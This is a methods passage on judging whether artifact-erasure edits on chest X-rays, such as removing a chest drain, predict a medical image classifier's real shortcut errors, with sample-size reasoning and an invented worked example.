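Real artifacts also come with other cues. A patient with a chest drain may also have several tubes and be lying in bed, and all of these can lead the model to the same wrong diagnosis. Erasing only the drain may then change the model's prediction little, as happened when Alavi changed one of eight planted artifacts at a time. A small gap on edited pairs would therefore predict errors on such images poorly, even if every edit were perfect.

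Synthetic gaps can also overestimate errors on real images, because researchers often paste an artifact where it rarely occurs. A model might respond strongly to a large black frame, but this would cause no errors at a hospital whose camera never produces one. The gap would still correctly measure the model's response.

### How to compare them directly

Estimating the correlation between synthetic gaps and real errors requires many models. If the correlation were 0.7 across ten models, the 95% interval would run from 0.13 to 0.92. With 30 models, it would run from 0.45 to 0.85. Measuring error rates on very few real images would usually weaken the correlation, because chance would change how the models rank.

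Training classifiers with different amounts of planted bias, as Weng and colleagues did for pacemakers, would be a convenient way to get enough models. But a high correlation between gaps and errors across these models would be fairly easy to get, since both should rise with the bias. Comparing models that learned from the same data would be more informative, because hospitals usually have to choose between models whose bias nobody controlled.

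Researchers need only one model to compare individual images. They could take real images that contain the artifact but have the conflicting label, erase the artifact, and see which errors disappear. In an invented example, a network wrongly reports a collapsed lung in 40 of 100 X-rays with a drain. Erasing the drain corrects 28 of these errors, while a control edit of the same size elsewhere corrects four. The drain then seems to account for about 24 of the 40 errors.

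The other 16 might come from a second tube, the patient's position, or lungs that are hard to read. If erasing the drain also lowers the scores of the 60 X-rays the network already got right, the average gap over all 100 will include many changes that correct no error. Reporting the gap separately for errors and correct predictions would show how much of it matters for diagnosis.
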